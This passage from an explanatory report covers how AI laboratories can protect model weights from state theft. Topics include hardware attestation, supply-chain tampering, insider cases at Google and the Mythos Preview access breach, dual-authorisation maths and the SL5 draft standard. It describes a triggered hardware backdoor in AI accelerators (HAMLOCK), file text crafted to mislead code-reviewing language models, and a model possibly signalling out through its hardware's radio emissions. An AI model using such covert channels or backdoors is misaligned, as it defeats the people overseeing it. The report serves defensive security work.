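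This order of events is the main strength of the scheme because it ties the certificate to one inspected machine, not merely to a genuine chip. To copy a key during shipping without leaving a trace, an attacker would have to open the case without setting off the switch. Tampering in the factory before the first photograph is harder to catch, because the photograph would show the altered board as the original. Somebody therefore has to compare the photograph with the design drawings as well. Apple commissioned an outside audit of the provisioning system's controls. An audit of this kind tests whether staff followed the procedures, and it offers less assurance that the procedures would defeat a state.

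Apple has since extended the service to machines it does not build. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a 2026 Apple post, describes running new workloads on Google's servers with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. All the hardware goes into an append-only ledger, which nobody can edit without leaving evidence, so anyone who slips in a server has to leave a permanent entry for it. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. This directly addresses attacks such as TEE.fail, since a key extracted from an Intel processor would no longer be enough. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during the summer.

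An AI laboratory could adopt most of these measures, but they would not let it tolerate compromised servers as Apple can. Apple can tolerate a few because it routes requests so that an attacker who controls one server cannot choose whose data reaches it and sees only a small share of the traffic. A laboratory has to prevent even the first compromise, because one server can be enough to expose all of a model's weights.

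### Cables and power supplies

Most parts of a data centre cannot sign anything. A laboratory with 10,000 servers, each with two power supplies and 20 cables, has 220,000 parts with no key and often no serial number that software can read. The NSA exploited such parts. According to R&D World, Der Spiegel reported that the agency's catalogue included monitor cables modified to capture what appears on the screen and USB sticks with hidden radio transmitters.

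A tapped cable gives a spy only what passes through it. A cable between two servers that encrypt their traffic yields only ciphertext, while a monitor cable at a researcher's desk carries everything the researcher reads on the screen. A power supply doesn't carry the data, but it can measure the machine's current draw from moment to moment, which may reveal something about a key. It also has electricity and space for a transmitter that could send a short secret, such as a key, out of a network with no outside connection.

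Laboratories can make these parts harder to target by buying ordinary models in bulk through a company that the attacker does not associate with the laboratory, then drawing from stock at random. They can also X-ray a part and compare it with a known good one. Thiergart and colleagues include physical inspection and counterfeit testing in their draft standard. Inspection is slow, so it makes most sense for the equipment closest to the weights and the equipment on the desks of people who can approve access to them.

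### Malicious circuits in AI hardware

Certificates do not help if the chip's designer or manufacturer is hostile, because the compromised chip will carry a genuine certificate from its maker. An open design such as Caliptra narrows the problem, since anyone can read its published circuits and CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to use them unmodified. But a buyer cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published files. Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022) lists integration at the chip factory and physical countermeasures among the things the specification leaves out.

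Engineers call a malicious circuit in a chip a hardware Trojan. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) showed how small one can be in an AI accelerator. The attackers slightly change a model's weights so that up to three of its neurons produce unusually high values when an image contains a chosen mark, such as a red square. On ordinary hardware the model still gives the right answer. On the altered chip, one circuit monitors a few bits of those neurons' values. When the values jump, it activates a second circuit, which changes the model's final scores to produce a wrong answer. The attack almost always worked in tests on four standard image datasets, and defences that examine only the model did not detect it. The circuits added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use.

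Amgain and colleagues conclude that the circuit is undetectable, but they did not run any hardware detection tests. They argue that such tests were impractical because the circuit activates only under very rare conditions and its size falls within the normal variation between chips. This argument is reasonable but untested. They limited their study to custom chips for small devices and excluded commercial GPUs, and they acknowledge that such attacks have not been widely observed on AI accelerators in use.

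The experiment has little bearing on theft, because it assumes an attacker who already has the model's weights and wants to corrupt its answers. It matters to a laboratory mainly because of the size of the circuit. A data-centre GPU can have more than 100 billion transistors, so a Trojan of 10,000 would make up a ten-millionth of the chip. That is a thousandth of the share that Amgain and colleagues considered too small to find. A circuit meant to help a thief could also be simple. It might weaken the random numbers the chip uses to make its keys, much as the export version of TETRA shortened keys to 32 bits, and leave the chip otherwise working normally.

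Research on detection is progressing, but it mostly addresses other faults. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitors inside an accelerator that learn the normal statistics of each layer of a model and raise an alarm when they change. The monitors are aimed at attacks that flip bits of the weights in memory. They detected up to 98% of these attacks on image models and between 74% and 95% on language models, while adding under 4% to chip area and roughly 10% to delay. They would not detect a circuit that leaks a key, because it leaves those statistics unchanged. The monitor is also part of the chip, so a hostile chipmaker would build it.

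A laboratory can further protect itself by designing its systems so that compromising one maker's chip is not enough to defeat the access controls. Apple does this for attestation by using two independent roots of trust. It is much harder to do for accelerators, because few companies make chips that can run a frontier model, and whichever chip the laboratory chooses will hold the unencrypted weights.

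### What inspection by sampling can find

Inspecting every board takes time, so a buyer may prefer to open a random sample. If m of N boards carry an alteration and the buyer inspects n of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

If an agency has altered 5 boards in a delivery of 10,000 and the laboratory inspects 100 at random, its chance of finding at least one altered board is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. It would have to inspect nearly 1,300 boards for an even chance and about 4,500 for a 95% chance. At half an hour each, inspecting 4,500 boards would take one person more than a year. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered board. If they miss half of them, the chance from a sample of 100 falls to about 2.5%.

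Sampling works far better against counterfeits, because a dishonest seller usually supplies many. If a fifth of the boards in a batch are fake, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one.

Even a 5% chance of discovery per delivery may worry a state that wants to repeat the operation. Over 20 such deliveries, the laboratory has about a 64% chance of finding at least one altered board, and a single find would expose the method and lead other customers to search their own machines. These odds hold only if the attacker cannot predict which boards the laboratory will inspect. If staff always open the first pallet or skip cartons marked urgent, an interceptor can put the altered boards where staff won't look.

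The laboratory can reduce the risk by deciding after delivery which boards go in which servers. If it picks 200 of the 10,000 at random for servers that will hold weights, the chance that any of the five altered boards is among them is just under 10%. It can then inspect all 200 in 100 hours. Random placement helps much less if most of the servers run the model, since an altered board will probably end up in one that holds the weights.

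A hostile design is present in every board of its type, so inspecting more boards or comparing them with each other does not help detect it. The inspection budget is better spent on having a specialist laboratory take one chip apart layer by layer and compare it with the design files, if the maker will provide them.

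## Many authorised users: the Google badge case and the Mythos access breach

Model weights can be taken from a laboratory where every device is genuine, because badge readers and login servers do not check who is holding a badge or why an employee wants a file. In December 2023, a Google intern scanned the badge of Linwei Ding, a software engineer, while Ding was in China promoting a company he had founded. In April 2026, a private chat group reportedly used a contractor's login to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its ability to assist cyberattacks. No attack on hardware has been reported in either case.

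### How Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train large AI models. The original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes the controls around that work. Employees had to scan a badge to enter, and some floors were open to only a few of them. Google identified and authenticated each device before it could join the network, and it required a second factor at login. Only people whose jobs concerned the trade secrets could read them. Ding was one of them, so he did not need to defeat any of these controls.

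From May 2022 he copied material from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Google's software for catching such transfers relied on details such as a document's author and original folder, which were lost when he copied the material into a new note. The Wire China, reporting on the trial, says Google's tracking software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If such software wrongly flagged one event in 10,000, staff would have 600 false alarms to investigate every day.

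In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, a much smaller transfer than his earlier ones. Some of the files contained information about other employees, and Google suspected that he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and Fuller closed the case. Logs that would have revealed the earlier uploads already existed, but Google's investigators did not search them until the end of the month, after an outsider told the company about Ding's pitch to investors in Beijing.

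Google suspended his network access about an hour after that tip. The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge and repeatedly tried and failed to log in. But he could still use his laptop, and he deleted thousands of PDFs from it before Google locked it remotely, about an hour after he arrived. A laboratory that suspends an account should lock the person's devices at the same time.

### The badge scans of December 2023

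After the tip, Google's investigators also watched recordings from the entrance to Ding's building and saw his intern scanning his badge. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* quotes the indictment as dating the scans to 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was going there to raise money, and that colleagues often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to come to the office.

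The badge scans put false entries in the attendance record. They gave nobody access to the trade secrets, since the uploads described in the charges had ended months earlier.

According to the indictment, Google collected badge scans and the network addresses of logins in one database so that it could raise an alert when an employee's badge and laptop appeared in different places. The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch in Ding's case, but nobody has publicly explained why. On 8 December somebody scanned Ding's badge in California, and on the same day he spoke to Fuller from China, where it was one in the morning. Fuller testified that Ding did not seem to be in the office, and checking that impression against the badge log would have produced evidence of deception.

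A state could make more ambitious use of a borrowed badge by sending a trained intruder into the building. The badge would open only the doors that its owner could open, and the intruder would still need a login, but being inside would make it easier to tamper with equipment. A guard who compares faces with photographs can stop this. At Google, cameras alone did not stop someone from using a borrowed badge, because nobody watched the recordings until they had another reason to.

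### What the courts decided about China

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August and let the seven for theft stand.

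Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises the prosecution's evidence of Ding's intent. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also said he intended to help two state-controlled entities, including by developing an AI supercomputer.

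Timing was the main weakness in this argument. Ding was charged with thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence about state customers came from autumn 2023. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have conceived the plan as early as May 2022, but Chhabria thought no reasonable jury could be sure of that. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had only formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also found no trial evidence that the people Ding worked with in China were connected to the state, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets.

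The trade secrets concerned chips, network cards and data-centre software, not model weights. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone. His lawyers called them personal notes, and their expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. But Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, so Google had lost control of them whatever he intended.

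Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes Chhabria calling the theft systematic and brazen. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the government is appealing the espionage acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

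In October the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, and MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that the department said had financed Zhisuan, along with three related firms. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, MiraclePlus denies having invested, although the indictment describes an agreement that gave one of its affiliates a 7% stake in return for capital. The sanctions reflect the US government's view but add no public evidence that the Chinese state directed the theft. The case is good evidence of how an authorised employee can get files out of a well-defended company, but we can learn little from it about how a state recruits one.

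### Access to Mythos through a contractor

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences first. Members of a private Discord chat channel reportedly gained access the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's credentials and gave the model harmless tasks.

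Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, it told reporters it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or anything outside that environment. The group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April.

None of these accounts suggests that the group stole the model's weights. Its members could send prompts and read the answers while the weights stayed on the servers. Anthropic can end such access by closing an account, but that wouldn't stop someone from using a copy of the weights. Access can still be very valuable to a state. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, and an attacker could look for similar flaws to exploit. A state could also train an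 imitation on the model's answers, though it would need a great many answers.

There is no public evidence that a state was involved. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess about China's abilities, and he offered no evidence of an intrusion. More usefully, he thought that thousands of people probably had access at the roughly 40 companies to which Anthropic had limited the model. Anthropic had to rely on each company to vet its staff and secure its logins.

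It is unclear whether the contractor's login required a security key. A key would have kept out a stranger who had stolen only a password, but the account's owner reportedly belonged to the group and could have used the key. If a logged-in user could reach the model just by guessing its address, the system did not check whether that user was authorised to use it. Such a check takes little effort to add and does not depend on keeping the address secret.

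### Recruitment, coercion and planted applicants

A state can obtain an authorised user by recruiting an employee, threatening one, or getting its own agent hired.

Recruitment can look like an ordinary job search. Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020, and the recruiter put him in touch with six companies over the next year and a half. One then offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. Its chairman later asked whether he knew Google's internal library and whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that what a person knew was not once they had left the job. Nothing in the public record ties this company's approach to an intelligence service, but a service could use a similar company as cover, and the employee might never learn who was paying.

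A case at Twitter has a firmer link to a state. In August 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, of acting as an agent of a foreign government, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Judgment of Acquittal*. An earlier document from the same court (2022) describes a charge based on his obtaining non-public account information and giving it to Saudi Arabia while he worked at Twitter. The US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) shows that the case was before that court in January 2026, so the verdict may not be final.

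A state can coerce an employee who would never take a bribe. It may threaten the employee's relatives, or blackmail the employee over a debt or an affair. Even someone who passed every background check honestly may be vulnerable. The laboratory's best chance of stopping this is to hear about the threat from the employee, who is unlikely to report it if that means losing the job. Promising paid leave and legal help could therefore protect the weights better than adding another questionnaire.

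Checks before hiring matter most against planted applicants, who take the job in order to steal, and these checks have to include the referees. Prosecutors said that Ding gave MiraclePlus the name of a Google vice-president as a reference, with an e-mail address that Ding had created, and that he downloaded a voice changer the day before a scheduled call. It is not clear that the call took place. An employer can avoid this trick by finding the referee's number independently. Checks before hiring would not have stopped Ding's theft, however, because he had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. The laboratory has to repeat its checks during employment, with the strictest vetting for the people closest to the weights.

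### How many people should have access

The security experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some wanted laboratories to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible.

Suppose each of n users has a probability p of being compromised in a given year, and that this happens to each of them independently. The chance that all of them stay loyal is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is compromised is

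P₁ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody knows the annual chance p that a given user at an AI laboratory is compromised. If it is 0.5%, the chance P₁ that at least one is compromised in a year is 9.5% for 20 users and 99.3% for 1,000. Those who wanted deep cuts in the number of users have a strong argument, though even with 20 users the chance of at least one compromise reaches 33% over four years.

For small values of p, the yearly risk depends almost entirely on n multiplied by p. Cutting 1,000 users to 100 lowers the yearly risk to 39%, and so does keeping all 1,000 and reducing p to 0.05%. An expert who thinks vetting can reduce p that much has some reason to call large cuts in users unnecessary. But a laboratory has no good way to measure p, though it can count its users, and a year without a known theft would not prove that vetting had worked.

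The value of p also depends on what counts as a compromise. Far more people would show a restricted model to their friends than would copy its weights for a foreign government. This may explain why Mythos Preview had unauthorised users within a day. The breach is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how many employees are spies.

### Requiring a second person

Dual authorisation makes a lone insider insufficient. If any two users can approve the release of the weights, the attacker needs at least two compromised users. To find that risk, subtract the chance that exactly one user is compromised from P₁:

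P₂ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p at 0.5%, this is 0.45% a year for 20 users but 96% for 1,000. The rule protects the larger group so little because 1,000 people can form 499,500 pairs, and any two compromised employees can defeat it if they find each other. A laboratory can remove most of these pairs by deciding in advance who may approve what. The table gives the yearly risk under several rules. The five custodians are named people with special responsibility for the weights, and the totals of 20 and 1,000 include them.

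| Who must approve | 20 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Any one user | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Any two users | 0.45% | 96% |
| Both members of a fixed pair | 0.025% | 1.2% |
| Two users, at least one of them a custodian | 0.20% | 2.5% |
| Two of the five custodians | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Fixed pairs are awkward because one person can't work while the other is on holiday. Custodians can cover for one another. If both approvals must come from custodians, the number of other employees no longer matters.

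These figures assume that every user is equally likely to be compromised, but an administrator who can read every file is a more attractive target than a new researcher. They also assume that each compromise is independent, when a state that has recruited one person can use them to reach others. If a recruit has a 20% chance of bringing in a colleague, the risk for 20 users under the any-two rule rises from 0.45% to at least 1.9%.

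Custodians are especially exposed, because a state that learns their names knows whom to approach. Suppose its efforts raise the chance of compromising each of the five custodians from 0.5% to 10%. The chance of compromising at least two then rises more than 300-fold, from 0.025% to 8.1%. The laboratory should keep the list of custodians confidential and focus much of its vetting on them.

Approaching people is risky for the state as well. If one approach in ten succeeds and employees report half of the rest, the state has about an 18% chance of recruiting one person before the first report and about a 3% chance of recruiting two. Dual authorisation therefore protects a laboratory much more if its staff readily report odd job offers.

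The second approver may also be honest but careless. Ding's intern scanned his badge for him as a favour, apparently without knowing why he needed it, and a colleague might approve a request for the same reason. Suppose there are 20 users, an honest approver lets through one malicious request in ten, and the insider tries only once. The yearly risk then rises from 0.45% to about 1.4%. An insider who can keep asking different colleagues is more likely to succeed, so a refusal should block the request and alert the security staff. The approver also needs enough information to judge the request, including which model is involved, where the output will go and how large it will be.

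### Narrow interfaces to the weights

Most people who work with a model need to send it prompts, run tests on it or train it further, but they do not need to copy its weights. A narrow interface is a program that carries out a short list of such operations for staff and returns only small results, so they can keep using the model without permission to read the weights file.

A limit on output makes a theft through this interface very slow. If each of k compromised users can extract at most L bytes a day, copying W bytes takes

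T = W/(kL)

A million tokens of text is about four megabytes. If each person were limited to that much a day, one user would need about 685 years to extract a terabyte. Among 1,000 users with p at 0.5%, an average of five would be compromised in a year, and together those five would need 137 years. This assumes they could turn all of the output into a copy of the weights, which would itself be difficult.

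The interface lets many people use the model while only a few can take it. If 20 engineers maintain the interface and the servers behind it while 980 other people only use it, n for direct theft is 20. The yearly risk falls from 99.3% to 9.5%, or to 0.45% if the engineers also need a second approval, without any job cuts. This resolves much of the disagreement among RAND's experts, since an expert who thinks a laboratory can't run with a few dozen people may still accept that only a few dozen should be able to read the file.

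The engineers remain a danger because they can change the interface. One of them could raise the output limit or add an operation that exports everything. Changes to the interface's code and settings therefore also need dual authorisation, as does any direct login to the servers. These events should be rare enough for staff to examine each one, which they could not do with six million uploads and downloads a day.

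The method works best when people only need the model's answers, but researchers often write their own training code, which has to run where it can read the weights. A malicious program could copy them to a shared disk under an innocuous filename. To prevent this, the laboratory can run each job on machines with no outside connection, keep the job's output in storage that the researcher cannot read, and release only scores and charts automatically. Anything larger would need a second person's approval. This will slow some work, especially research into a model's internal calculations, which can produce gigabytes of data in an afternoon.

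Ideas are harder to protect this way than weights, because people can remember ideas they understand but can't memorise a terabyte of weights. Google could have stopped Ding from copying text and screenshots out of its internal pages, but he had to read some of them to do his job.

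## The SL5 standard of 2026 and how far the laboratories are from it

A narrow interface to the weights is software, so an attacker who takes over the server behind it can ignore its limits. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard meant to protect the weights even if that happens. Under the draft, the weights stay on an isolated network and hardware caps how fast data can leave. A spy with a valid badge, login and decryption key might still need months to send a frontier model's weights out under such a cap.

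The draft is version 0.1 and far from complete. It adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, but only for things a laboratory must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though not all of those thanked necessarily endorse the text.

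### An isolated network and its weight enclaves

The SL5 Network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can cover several buildings joined by encrypted links, but every computer on it must be in a Red Zone, a room built to the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, and wireless devices are forbidden. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors with sensors that detect anyone following close behind.

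Network isolation is the main defense against stolen and replayed sessions. Storm-2372 and the intruder at Okta used their tokens over the internet from their own machines. On an isolated network, an outside attacker cannot reach the server to use a stolen token or a session forged with a stolen signing key. The attacker first has to get a person or a device into the building. The doors require more than one proof of identity, so a colleague could not open them with only a borrowed badge.

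This network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, which hold the systems that need direct access to the weights for training, fine-tuning, running models and studying their internal calculations. Each enclave occupies a single building, and two enclaves may not connect directly over a network. Staff who need to move more data than the outbound cap allows must carry it on encrypted disks. All other work happens outside the enclaves, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves.

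### Signed code only

All code in an enclave must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so a researcher cannot type a command and see the result immediately. These rules stop an intruder with a stolen session from running a program that copies the weights.

An attacker can instead try to get a hostile program approved, by recruiting a reviewer or stealing the signing key. Laboratories also use language models to review code, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a file can contain text designed to mislead the model. They therefore want all outside data held in a separate staging area while automatic detectors screen it and people review what the detectors flag. They admit that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

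### Accelerators that do not rely on the host

Accelerators such as Nvidia's Blackwell rely partly on the server's main processor, or host, whose protections DDRop and TEE.fail defeated. The draft requires accelerators that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host:

1. Two accelerators authenticate each other with keys from their own hardware, without asking the host to vouch for either.
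2. Each can sign a report of the firmware it started with, which a sender checks before releasing any data.
3. Weights arrive encrypted. The receiving accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory before it decrypts them.
4. The accelerator encrypts whatever it sends out before it lets the host back in. It also encrypts its traffic with other accelerators.

This addresses spoofing with a key stolen from the main processor, because the forged report would come from the wrong chip. It should also make memory replay less useful, because the decrypted weights never enter the removable memory modules that Battering RAM tampered with. It does not by itself stop a relay to a genuine accelerator elsewhere, so the laboratory still needs a register of its own chips. The accelerator's maker remains a target, because the accelerators accept any firmware with the maker's signature.

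Signed programs can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one approved program copies data between two areas of an accelerator's memory, and another sends the contents of an output area to the host. Both are harmless in normal use, but a hostile host could use the first to copy the weights into the output area and the second to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and note that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

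They suggest two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept only an approved sequence of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or the laboratory could fuse many small operations into one large program and verify that it leaks nothing. The second remedy doesn't require the chipmaker's help, but it makes the laboratory's software harder to write.

### Two encryptors from different suppliers

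Traffic between two buildings passes through at least two encryptors in a row, made by different companies. A state with a backdoor into one, like the backdoor in the export version of TETRA, would still have to break the other's encryption. If a state has a 10% chance of being able to break each of two encryptors, and those chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of being able to read the traffic.

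The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers. That may not be enough, since EUCLEAK affected products from several companies that all used Infineon's chips. Two encryptors from different manufacturers could also run the same algorithm, and a mathematical break of the kind that worried the NSA in December would then weaken both. A buyer should compare the encryptors' chips, software libraries and algorithms as well as their manufacturers.

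The draft also requires physical protection, such as hardened conduits with alarms, for cables that carry any traffic from a weight enclave out of the Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary government rules for rooms that handle classified information require this only for unencrypted traffic. The broader requirement makes it harder for a spy to record encrypted weights and keep them until someone breaks the encryption algorithm.

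### Vetting tiers and two-person presence

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to custodians of the weights. All staff fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, the laboratory also interviews the applicant and their referees. Staff at the third level and above have to report foreign contacts, and those at the top two levels also have to report travel. Custodians also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

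Under the draft, the laboratory rescreens staff at the lowest level every 18 months and custodians every 13. If a spy recruited a custodian at a random moment, the next screening would be about six and a half months away, on average. The draft relies on continuous monitoring between screenings, which gets more intensive at each higher level.

Only custodians may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The two-person presence rule is meant to prevent tampering, such as fitting an interposer during a repair, but it works only if the second person knows what the repair should look like. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must also approve any operation on the weights.

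These rules could require many custodians. Anyone using the SL5 Network must sit in a Red Zone, and every researcher there must be a custodian or be escorted by one. If one custodian can watch ten people, an office of 500 researchers needs 50 custodians on duty. At the 0.5% annual risk per person assumed earlier, the chance that at least two custodians are compromised in a year rises from 0.025% with five custodians to 2.6% with 50. A laboratory could avoid this by making the custodians of the weights a much smaller group than the people cleared to supervise an office, but the draft gives both jobs to the same level.

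### Testing accelerators before accepting them

Under the draft, the laboratory tests a sample of the accelerators before accepting a delivery. It tries to read protected memory from the host, checks that attestation reports verify, and checks that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft separately calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical parts, before first use and periodically afterwards.

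The first group of tests would catch counterfeits and hardware models that lack the advertised protection. They would probably miss a substituted component that behaves normally until it receives a secret signal. If only a few boards were altered, a small sample is also unlikely to include one. The draft therefore also asks chipmakers to protect their products during design and manufacture, over which a laboratory has little control.

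### The cap on outbound data

The outbound cap differs from the other controls because it does not depend on who is sending the data. A badge reader or a key-management service can mistake a spy for an employee, but a device that passes only one megabit a second treats both alike. If the weights fill W bits and the cap is B bits a second, sending them takes at least

T = W/B

The times below are for 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits. The last column assumes four bytes of text per token and no compression.

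| Outbound cap | Time to send 2 terabytes | Text output it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 3.1 million |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 310,000 |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 31,000 |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5 years | 3,100 |

A cap of one megabit per second would let about 1,000 AI agents each send out 30 tokens a second, which might be enough for a team doing internal research. A public chatbot answering a million people at once would need roughly a gigabit per second, and at that speed an attacker could copy the weights out in an afternoon. The cap therefore suits a laboratory that automates its own research far better than a mass-market product. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if a model is much larger than the output people need from it.

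A laboratory can get more useful work through a slow link by sending less data. Models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and the enclave can delete that text and pass on only the answer. It can also summarise results before they leave. A very capable model could stay in the enclave and send short plans for experiments to weaker models outside, which would run them.

A thief can also speed up the copying. Storing each weight with a quarter of the bits reduces the time from 185 days to about 46, with some loss of quality. If the laboratory runs the same model in four enclaves, each with its own cap, the thief can take a quarter of the compressed file from each and finish in under 12 days. The laboratory should therefore set one cap for all its enclaves combined and allow for compression when choosing it.

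Monitoring helps because stolen data has to share the link with genuine output. If security staff can detect any hidden traffic above 1% of a one-megabit-per-second link, a thief who stays below that level would need about 50 years to take 2 terabytes. The draft recommends such monitoring but does not rely on it, because the cap slows the theft even if nobody notices. It sets no figure for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question.

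### What can still leave

Encrypted disks are the most obvious way around the cap, and the draft requires them for large transfers. A courier who delivers one 2-terabyte disk a day moves data at an average of 185 megabits a second. Anyone who steals the disk and its key has the whole model. Even under a cap of one megabit a second, a 256-bit key would get through in about a quarter of a millisecond, so a thief who already has the disk needs only brief access to the capped link to get the key.

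The laboratory can make theft harder by splitting the key K into two parts. It draws a random number K₁ of the same length and computes K₂ = K ⊕ K₁, where ⊕ means comparing the numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Either part alone reveals nothing about K, but K₁ ⊕ K₂ restores K. If two people carry the parts by separate routes, a thief needs the disk and both parts. The draft mentions split keys as one way to enforce dual authorisation.

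Research ideas can also be sent over a slow link. A ten-page description of a new training method is about 30 kilobytes, which takes a quarter of a second to send at one megabit per second. A thief could also collect a model's answers to train an imitation. Either way, the material reaches only the wider SL5 Network, which has no outside connection, so someone still has to get it out of a guarded room. The main defences against this are the vetting tiers and the two-person rule.

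Radio emissions can leak keys without passing through the capped link. The draft requires the enclaves to have metal racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues also consider whether an advanced model could send messages by varying the emissions of its own hardware.

### A secure weight module

An enclave is a large collection of computers whose administrators can change how it works. A secure weight module would be much smaller and harder to change. Gekker and colleagues describe it as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights from theft or misuse. The leaders they consulted ranked its development eighth in importance among measures for AI security. The same leaders judged a much simpler measure, an open library of security tools and guidance, to be the most cost-effective.

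The module resembles the hardware security module that guards signing keys. It would accept prompts and return answers, but it would have no command for exporting the weights. An attacker who took over the server around it could query the model until somebody cut the connection, but could not copy the weights.

Building a tamper-protected module for model weights is much harder than building one that guards keys. A signing key takes up a few dozen bytes, while a 2-terabyte model needs at least ten accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each. Everything that handles unencrypted weights would have to be inside the tamper protection, including those accelerators and the connections between them. If the module erased the weights when it detected an attack, the laboratory would need a backup, which a thief could target instead.

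A module is poorly suited to training, which changes the weights constantly and uses code that researchers often alter. Running a finished model requires only a few fixed operations, so a module would suit the inference data centres that RAND now considers possible to build at SL5.

### Gaps that the authors admit

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no accelerator on sale has all the protection they ask for, least of all against physical attacks. Security features take years to develop and have to be in a chip's design before production starts, so a laboratory that wants them by 2028 has to negotiate with the chipmakers now. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that suitable chips will arrive in time.

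The draft also leaves open whether any private company can vet people well enough. A company can use only the records the law lets it see, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors its staff. The draft has no settled way to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. It proposes government help, including classified contracts, shared information and new legal powers. A laboratory would also certify its own Red Zones, and the draft does not settle how much assurance that gives compared with a government inspection.

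Training one model across several data centres may be impossible under these rules, because the centres have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. At one megabit a second, each 2-terabyte exchange would take half a year. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying the updates on disks once a day, but they call the idea speculative. They also don't know whether several encryptors in a row would be enough to secure a long-distance connection against a state.

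### How much security is worth the delay

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about whether measures like these are worthwhile. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough, while others thought no system would much hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about output limits and how much productivity a laboratory could tolerate losing.

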